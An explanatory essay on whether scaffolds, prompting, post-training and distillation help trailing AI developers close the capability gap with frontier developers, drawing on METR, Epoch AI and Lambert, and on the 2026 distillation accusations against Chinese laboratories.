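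Scaffolds that took far more work to build made no clear difference in another test. METR, a research organisation, rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products for programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold. GPT-5 seemed to do slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, another METR scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token allowance barely changed the result.

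METR notes that programmers normally check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas its own tests give the agent no human help. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further assistance even though no user was present. A company's polished scaffold may therefore help its customers a lot even if it adds very little in a test like this. The result also suggests that a competent simple scaffold already provides much of the benefit, so gains measured against no scaffold, or a poor one, exaggerate what further refinement can add.

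The cost of running an enhancement varies as much as the gain from it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS used 80 times the compute of an ordinary answer, but a later count came to 168 times, which the developers of LATS thought was about right. In Starace's experiment, by contrast, the combination of Gemini 3.1 Pro and writing a plan first was the cheapest at both levels of difficulty and the most accurate on the harder tasks.

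### Combining enhancements

Multiplying the separate gains of several enhancements quickly gives absurd totals. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. The closest to a direct test in their survey is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved went from 6.7 percent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2. Together the six techniques were worth more than a sixfold increase in compute, but three of them did nothing or slightly lowered the score when they were added.

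The most detailed attempt to estimate combined gains comes from Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written in 2024 for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model might become as people found new ways to enhance it. They first adjusted the published gains to an imagined average task, usually downward. Then they gave each technique an exponent for how well it combines with earlier ones:

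combined gain = larger gain × (smaller gain)^c

The gains multiply in full if *c* is 1, and the smaller one adds nothing if *c* is 0. They use 26 for the gain from solved examples in the prompt, 3 for chain of thought and 0.5 for *c*, which gives a combined gain of 45 instead of 78.

To combine the five categories of enhancement, Lifland and colleagues ranked them from the largest gain to the smallest, applied exponents of 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, each 0.6 times the one before, and multiplied the results. Their final category totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula gives a combined total of about 45,000, compared with about 860 million from simple multiplication. Changing the constant from 0.6 to 0.3 would give about 1,200, and changing it to 0.8 would give 2.4 million.

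Lifland and colleagues chose the constant, 0.6, largely by intuition, so the total is not really a measurement. Even 45,000 is hard to believe, because a gain of that size would have made GPT-3 perform like an unenhanced model trained with about 700 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The trend over time is less extreme but depends just as much on the constant. Their central estimate was that combined gains had grown about tenfold a year, but the constants they considered defensible gave estimates from fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

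One piece of evidence seemed to favour a higher constant. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but on HotpotQA they calculated gains of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,800 for both, slightly more than full multiplication would give. They were rightly unsure whether they had read the results correctly. They treated LATS's 39 points as its gain without ReAct, while Davidson and colleagues had measured the same 39 points from ReAct's score. If Davidson's group was right, there is no figure for LATS alone, and we can learn little from the comparison about how the two combine.

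More recent experiments show that some enhancements overlap while others correct different mistakes and can usefully be combined, so a single exponent can't represent both cases. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), researchers asked models how competing firms choose their positions in a market. Instructions to reason in a set order helped a standard model but made a reasoning model worse, apparently because it already had its own way of working through the problem. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), by contrast, several AI models wrote scaffolds for a smaller one, GPT-5.4-mini, and scaffolds from different models fixed partly different errors.

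Compute requirements also multiply when enhancements are combined. A model that writes answers ten times as long and produces 100 of them for each question needs about 1,000 times the usual compute. Lifland and colleagues noted that part of the growth in their totals came from people using more compute on enhancements, so progress with fixed compute would have been slower. They recommended that future work mostly track performance itself, on tests close to the danger in question, and experiment with combinations of enhancements on a fixed base model.

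### Why the dispute needs two figures

The verifier's gain of 26 is for the small model only. Calculating the effect on the compute ratio also requires the large model's gain from its own verifier. To tell whether enhancements help trailing developers catch up, researchers therefore need to measure the same enhancement on both a weak and a strong base model.

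## Checking whether both sides gain equally

An enhancement narrows the gap only if it helps trailing developers more than it helps frontier developers. Anson Ho treats this as the key condition in an Epoch AI essay on companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute. If a technique gives the frontier developer a threefold gain, it has to give the trailing developer a sixfold gain to narrow a tenfold gap to fivefold.

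Ho considers three ways for a trailing laboratory to gain such an advantage. It could invent better methods faster than frontier laboratories do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). He finds distillation the most promising. Only invention could take a laboratory past the frontier, but he doubts that it gives the laboratory with less compute an advantage.

### Inventing techniques

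A shortage of compute does encourage developers to use it more efficiently. Ho credits DeepSeek with several inventions that save compute, and he thinks poorer laboratories may be more willing to try risky ideas. A frontier developer's training runs are many times larger, so an idea that fails wastes many times more compute.

But developers also need compute to find out whether an idea works. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on the final training of the models they release. Frontier companies can also pay more for talent. Ho puts the salary of a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models and the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

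Some advances also give larger gains to developers with more compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute.

They first estimated gains from published results. On English-to-French translation, for example, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations did at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23. Then they ran their own tests on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps without any of the techniques and recorded its final loss. A technique that reached the same loss in 25,000 steps had a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

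| Technique | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the model works on each token) | dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token is compared with only some earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
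| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model writes) | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the model in a steady range) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | independent | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
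| The three independent techniques together | independent | no estimate | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The published results suggest that the biggest advances need scale, but the experiments are less clear. The two compute-dependent techniques hurt the smaller model and had almost no effect on the larger one, so their effect improved with model size, as expected, but they still weren't useful. The result for the larger model is puzzling because it reached a lower loss than the baseline with either technique, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

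The combined gain from the compute-independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain differed as much between a frontier and a trailing developer, these techniques would cut the compute ratio almost in half. But two tiny models are too few to establish a trend, and neither was fully trained. The original nanoGPT model, on which the experiment was based, takes about 600,000 steps to train fully.

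*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives better evidence about the transformer, because it compares whole curves of loss against compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a much lower one. Later refinements to the transformer, and a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, seemed to give about the same gain at every scale tested. None of these techniques helps a smaller developer more, so Ho's condition would fail for all of them.

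Henry Josephson, who worked on the experiments with Sanderson, estimates that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, lead author of the 2023 survey of enhancements. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than an independent researcher has.

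That reply applies more to the gap between independent researchers and large companies than to the gaps among large companies. A laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute still trains models thousands of times larger than the ones in this experiment. DeepSeek used mixture of experts very successfully despite export controls on its chips. The evidence also concerns pre-training, which a team that downloads a finished model doesn't do. Sanderson and colleagues excluded techniques applied when a model is in use, and Josephson expects post-training to behave differently because researchers often run many experiments on smaller models. Testing a new prompt or scaffold can take even less compute.

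Frontier developers can also run more copies of the best models to help with their research. In April 2026, Ho judged the benefit to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### Copying techniques

Discovering that something works usually takes more resources than repeating it. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, it published only limited information about it, but a small academic team came close to reproducing the system within seven months. Several companies produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because competitors try harder once they know something is possible.

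Scaffolds are even easier to copy. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NanoHarness, a small scaffold built from five common components, including file tools, a task list and helper agents. It was tested on ProgramBench, where a model has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The open-weight model Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in a minimal scaffold, 50.3 in NanoHarness and 52.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code. NanoHarness therefore provided almost four-fifths of the gain from a frontier developer's product. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was very similar.

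A copied training method takes longer to produce gains. Ho notes that even if a trailing laboratory understood a new method on the day the frontier model came out, it might need three months to train a model with it, and frontier models would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing their own research.

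Copying also works in both directions. Frontier developers read published papers and can examine open-weight models in detail. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but also from universities to the richest companies. Open publication may even favour frontier developers, since they can learn from everything DeepSeek publishes while keeping their own methods secret.

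*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of compute, shared technical progress and each company's private methods. Compute mostly determines which developers are at the frontier. Below the frontier, shared progress and private methods contribute about equally to building smaller models that perform well for their cost. A trailing developer can therefore gain a lot from good methods, but it can get only part of that gain from public knowledge.

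### What the developer has already done

A customer who builds on a finished model may find that its developer has already used the best enhancements. METR tested this in March 2024 by comparing OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 with METR's own attempts to improve the model further.

The test had 195 tasks that required an agent to act over several steps, such as fixing a server, writing a web service or finding an answer online. METR first ran GPT-4 without post-training in a simple scaffold. Then it ran two versions that OpenAI had post-trained, from March and June 2023. Finally, METR improved the scaffold around the June version by changing the prompts and adding tools for browsing and editing files. In the most elaborate agent, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

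| GPT-4 agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Raw model, simple scaffold | 5% |
| After OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 30% |
| After OpenAI's post-training, METR's best scaffold | 38% |

OpenAI's work improved performance about three times as much as METR's, and METR's 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did worse than METR's simple one. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model a much more capable agent once its developer has competently trained it to be one.

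METR also ran its scaffolds on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the best scaffold, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 improved performance about as much as OpenAI's post-training did. This implies that GPT-3.5 Turbo completed about 12 percent of the tasks with that scaffold, far fewer than GPT-4 completed with the simple one. LATS had earlier enabled GPT-3.5 to outperform an unenhanced GPT-4 on programming problems, but METR's methods did not achieve this on a wider range of tasks.

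The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4, because METR developed most of its improvements on that model and then transferred them to GPT-3.5. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4 model, and it chose some tasks because a related agent could solve them. Both choices could have exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's post-training. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and people with full access to the weights might have achieved more.

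METR's experiment is now old, and Athanor has since shown that agents can match a company's own post-training of a small open-weight model. But METR's result still explains why it matters which model a trailing developer starts from. A team that starts from a raw model can still make the large first gain. The developer of a well-trained model has already made that gain, so a team starting there can add only the improvements that remain.

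### Equal gains and diminishing returns

Even if both sides gain by the same factor, the weaker one may get more out of it, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. This is the argument of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the source of the earlier comparison between a fixed budget of $1,000 and one that grows every year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a model's loss depends on its effective training compute *C* in this way:

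loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text isn't perfectly predictable. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, which puts both models 0.85 above the floor. Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms improve, which together increase the fixed-budget developer's effective compute about 3.9-fold. The richer developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year because it also spends more each year.

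At these rates, the distance from the floor shrinks by 19 percent a year for the poorer developer and by 34 percent for the richer one:

| Years since the start | Poorer developer, above the floor | Richer developer, above the floor | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap shrinks after its peak because the richer developer has so little left to gain.

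This is compatible with Ho's argument, because he looks at the ratio, while Gundlach and colleagues look at the loss. An enhancement worth a fivefold increase in compute removes 22 percent of either model's distance from the floor. When the gap is at its peak, this lowers the loss by 0.09 for the weaker model and 0.05 for the stronger, so the gap in loss narrows while the ratio stays the same.

Several of the assumptions are open to question. An earlier study of language models found an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, and with that value the gap would take nine or ten years to peak. Fogelson and colleagues, who later extended the argument, point out that frontier developers can keep some improvements to themselves. This would slow convergence, but the gap in loss would still close eventually as long as some progress was shared. They treat inventions that work better at scale as equivalent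 to faster growth in the richer developer's budget.

The historical evidence was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best model available at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores on a knowledge test had converged quickly. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they called that result inconclusive.

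The main objection is that a small difference in loss or benchmark score may not mean a small difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to convert loss into scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. No model in their data scored above 80 percent, so the curve levels off there and any two models on it must eventually converge. That ceiling comes from the models and test they used. They acknowledge that convergence on a benchmark may only reflect how limited the task is, and that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in skill. For example, very few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

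They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 5 percent error, which of two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 after ten years. No ordinary user could do this, because it requires seeing the exact probability that each model gives to each word. Still, 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models have become practically the same.

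Fogelson and colleagues suggest it may be better to count how many times a model's error rate has halved. Under the same scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, whatever the starting rate. An enhancement that halves both models' error rates therefore narrows the gap in points without changing the compute ratio. A comparison of who gains more should include the share of errors an enhancement removes as well as the points it adds.

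### The same scaffold on weak and strong models

Many impressive results about scaffolds come from giving the improved scaffold only to the weaker model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the best automatically written scaffold lifted GPT-5.4-mini above the larger GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks, but GPT-5.4 had no scaffold. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an optimised scaffold took Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, past a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on questions that require combining several facts, but the larger model was using the original scaffold. Qwen3-8B also improved unevenly, answering more questions correctly on the first attempt but becoming less able to solve the harder ones.

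Better comparisons give both models the same scaffold. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and in OpenCode, a full product for programmers. Besides ProgramBench, they used SWE-bench Pro, in which the model repairs faults in existing software. They also collected published scores for Claude models on a similar test, SWE-bench Verified. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on puzzles hidden in very long texts. Each model first received the whole text in one prompt, then worked through it with several scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) compared scaffolds on long tasks that involve several languages.

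The table gives scores in percent, or only the change in percentage points. The weaker model gained more in the top three rows, and the stronger one gained more in the other three.

| Test and change of scaffold | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 52.8 to 66.4 | Claude 4 Sonnet: 64.9 to 70.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro: from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode | Qwen3-Max: +6.0 | Qwen3.7-Max: +2.7 |
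| LongHarness: from a single prompt to mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3: 9.5 to 42.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 60 to 68 |
| LongHarness: from a single prompt to mini-SWE-agent | Kimi-K2.6: 0 to 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 60 to 68 |
| ProgramBench: from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode | Older Qwen models: no consistent gain | Qwen3.7-Max: 42.9 to 51.7 |
| PolyWorkBench: from Codex to Claude Code | GLM-5.1: 78.1 to 78.5 | Claude Opus 4.8: 69.8 to 92.3 |

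The ceiling at 100 percent does not fully explain the larger gains for weaker models, because the enhancements also removed a larger share of those models' failures. OpenHands removed 29 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 16 percent of Claude 4 Sonnet's. In LongHarness, the scaffold removed 36 percent of GLM-5.3's failures and 20 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which cut the gap between the two models from 50.5 points to 25.5. This is the clearest case in the table of a cheap enhancement helping a trailing developer's open-weight model catch up with a frontier model.

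One likely reason is that newer models have already learned much of what the scaffold provides. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically for software repair, which has received a lot of attention. Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, fit this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on software repair ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. Better scaffolds may explain part of the narrower range, because the survey doesn't list the same scaffolds for the older and newer models.

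A model can also be too weak to use a scaffold. In LongHarness, Kimi-K2.6 gained almost nothing from any of the four scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the intermediate DeepSeek models more, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, in which the weakest models can't manage a complicated scaffold and the strongest can solve many of the tasks without one.

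The same idea would explain the ProgramBench results. Writing a whole program is much harder than repairing one, so even the newest Qwen model still needed help, and the older ones couldn't use it consistently. If this pattern is general, a scaffold helps a model most on tasks just beyond what it can do alone. Trailing models would then gain more on tasks that frontier models have largely mastered, and frontier models would gain more on the hardest new ones. A study could find either result depending on when its designers wrote the test.

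PolyWorkBench shows that the fit between a model and a scaffold also matters. GLM-5.1 scored 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenAI's Codex, but 14 points lower in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic also makes Claude, and a company that develops both a model and a scaffold can adapt each to the other. The survey of agent systems estimates that developers' own scaffolds give them an advantage of 2 to 4 percent over the best open ones on software repair. However, developers don't keep the whole benefit of their scaffolds, since Claude Code also raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on ProgramBench by 9 points.

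Finally, the same scaffold can raise costs more for some models than for others. In LongHarness, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.82 per puzzle with either a single prompt or mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3's cost rose from $0.95 with a single prompt to $3.00 with mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, improved from 0 to 33 percent, but its cost rose from $0.34 to $5.32.

Such measurements are much scarcer for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that post-training mainly brings out abilities a model already has from pre-training. Larger base models can therefore absorb more varied improvements, and stronger ones make better starting points for reinforcement learning. If Lambert is right, post-training favours the frontier. But his numerical example is a small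 open model, OLMoE, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 with almost no change to its pre-training. Athanor improved a four-billion-parameter model even more. Neither example includes a frontier-sized model trained in the same way, so they show how much a small model can gain but not whether a large one would gain more.

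## Training on the frontier's own outputs

Distillation meets Ho's condition more clearly than any other enhancement, because a trailing developer can usually choose among several stronger models to distill from, while the developer of the world's strongest model has none.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and filters out the bad ones, for example by running any code they contain. Then it fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text token by token. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert puts the usual number of prompts at around a million and thinks finding good ones is now often the hardest part.

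Researchers originally used "distillation" for a more demanding method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. In it, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Lambert's February 2026 essay for Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, points out that frontier developers don't give customers these probabilities. A rival therefore has to train on the finished text.

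Frontier developers also distil their own models, but mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. To improve their best model they need another source of examples, so they pay experts in fields such as mathematics, medicine or finance to solve tasks and write down their reasoning. The companies that organise this work earn billions of dollars. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, describes this use of experts as distilling from humans. Chinese laboratories then distil from the resulting models, which costs far less and gives much of the same quality.

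### An early disappointment

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. The models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

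On tests of knowledge, programming and factual questions, however, the students did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also gave a list 13 percent of the time and the best-trained student 81 percent, about as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The students sounded just as confident when they were wrong, and crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the errors.

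Narrow imitation worked much better. In one experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write roughly 6,000 short factual questions with answers, similar to those in the Natural Questions test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on that test. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | After general conversations | After similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
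| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT on this one task. General conversations made both students worse.

Gudibande's group concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that light fine-tuning only helps it use that knowledge. Fine-tuning on answers the model has no basis for may even train it to guess. A larger base model helped far more than additional ChatGPT data, so the group advised open developers to work on better base models. They also thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a much larger and more varied set of examples, and open developers later had both this and better base models.

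### What reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace, the work a reasoning model writes out before answering, shows the student model how the teacher reached its result, including false starts and corrections. An ordinary chatbot's answer contains much less of this.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest demonstration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program rewarded correct results. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This took 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total, and each attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

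DeepSeek then trained the more polished R1 and passed on its abilities to smaller models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples. At around 5,000 tokens each, that makes 4 billion tokens, some 27 times the most that Gudibande's group used but tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had pre-trained R1's base model. Epoch AI lists the results for four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

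| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

All four students had the same teacher, so the differences between them come mainly from their base models. AIME scores drop by only about 3 points between the 32- and 14-billion-parameter students, but by almost 27 between the 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter ones. Even the smallest student does well on the easier MATH problems, so a developer who tested only on MATH would hardly notice the loss of ability.

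The GPQA scores are closer to what Gudibande's group would have predicted. These science questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, so a student that has learned a method from a trace still has to know the relevant chemistry. The largest student is 9 points behind its teacher on GPQA, compared with 3 on MATH.

For a team with a small model, copying a stronger model also worked better than reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the distilled models beat small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. It describes the distilled models' training as supervised fine-tuning on a data set, whereas a note in Epoch AI's essay says they had access to R1's probabilities. The 800,000 written examples suggest that the fine-tuning description is right, in which case an outsider with only R1's text could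 have done the same.

### Ho's estimate

In the same essay, Ho estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a trailing developer needs by a factor of several. He thinks it probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, except on narrow capabilities.

Ho's first piece of evidence is the R1 series. Without distillation, Qwen2.5 models would have needed several times more pre-training compute to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more to match them on MATH. Ho found it suspicious that the two estimates differed so much, and looked for evidence about broader abilities.

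One example is Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo's training, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. The other is the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

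A threefold saving would cut a compute ratio of 10 to 3.3. At the fivefold yearly growth used in the earlier worked example, the time lag would fall from 17 months to 9. A sixfold saving would reduce it to about 4 months, so the uncertainty in Ho's "several-fold" matters a good deal.

The evidence for it is thin, as Ho himself says. A saving in parameters doesn't translate directly into a saving in training compute. Mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall, and distilled models may be better at benchmarks than at other work. OpenAI has complete access to the teachers of its mini models, and a rival would not. None of these examples involves a very large student model trained to match the frontier, which is the case that matters most here.

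Distillation looks more efficient than it is because some of the work is done in somebody else's data centre. The teacher model uses compute to write its answers, and the student's developer pays for that compute in the price of each query. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, useful to laboratories that have money but can't buy enough chips.

### The accusations of February 2026

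In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaching its terms by training on outputs from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewording politically sensitive answers |
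| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical data about the accounts, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. An article in Just Security reaches a similar conclusion and adds that OpenAI had also complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

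None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's commerce ministry later said that such accusations had no factual or legal basis. DeepSeek's R1 paper offers something like a partial defence against the older suspicion that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. It says DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This doesn't cover later stages of training, where distillation usually takes place.

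Anthropic's figures measure how much Claude wrote for these companies, not how much their models improved. In his February essay for Interconnects, Lambert tried to estimate the effect from the volume. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens together. That would be enough to make a real difference to post-training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion. He thought the effect on DeepSeek would be negligible. He may have underestimated it, because on the same assumption DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion used to train the R1 students. But DeepSeek collected only a fifth as many examples as were used for those students, and some of them were for grading or political rewording.

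Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports export controls on AI chips, and argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed. Lambert has an interest on the other side, since he builds open models and opposes restrictions on distillation.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became more heated in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report on the accusation, describes the public evidence. K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it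 did so in a significant share of its answers.

Such answers are good evidence that K3's training data contained text from Claude. Lambert agrees, and says a model typically learns to answer this way during fine-tuning. But the answers don't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers made this objection at the time, and that some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

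Commentators with different sympathies agreed that distillation was not the main explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude, probably Fable, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter a Chinese competitor, said much the same in Big Technology's collection of reactions, *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Lambert doubted that Fable had contributed at all, because it had come out too recently. That argument is not conclusive, because MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, although collecting data is only the start of a long process.

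Lambert disagreed mainly with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argued that distillation is becoming more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply in *Open models recap* that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that grading them all with a frontier model would be extremely expensive and slow. It also might not work better than using a smaller grader that the laboratory had trained for the purpose. The figures in Anthropic's statement fit this reply, since all of DeepSeek's exchanges together would cover less than 1 percent of a run of 20 million attempts.

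Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, yet hardly anyone has. This is a good argument that distillation isn't the complete explanation, but it doesn't show whether K3 would have been noticeably worse without Claude's outputs. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without them, and Brand doubts that a company accused of taking the data will ever publish such a comparison.

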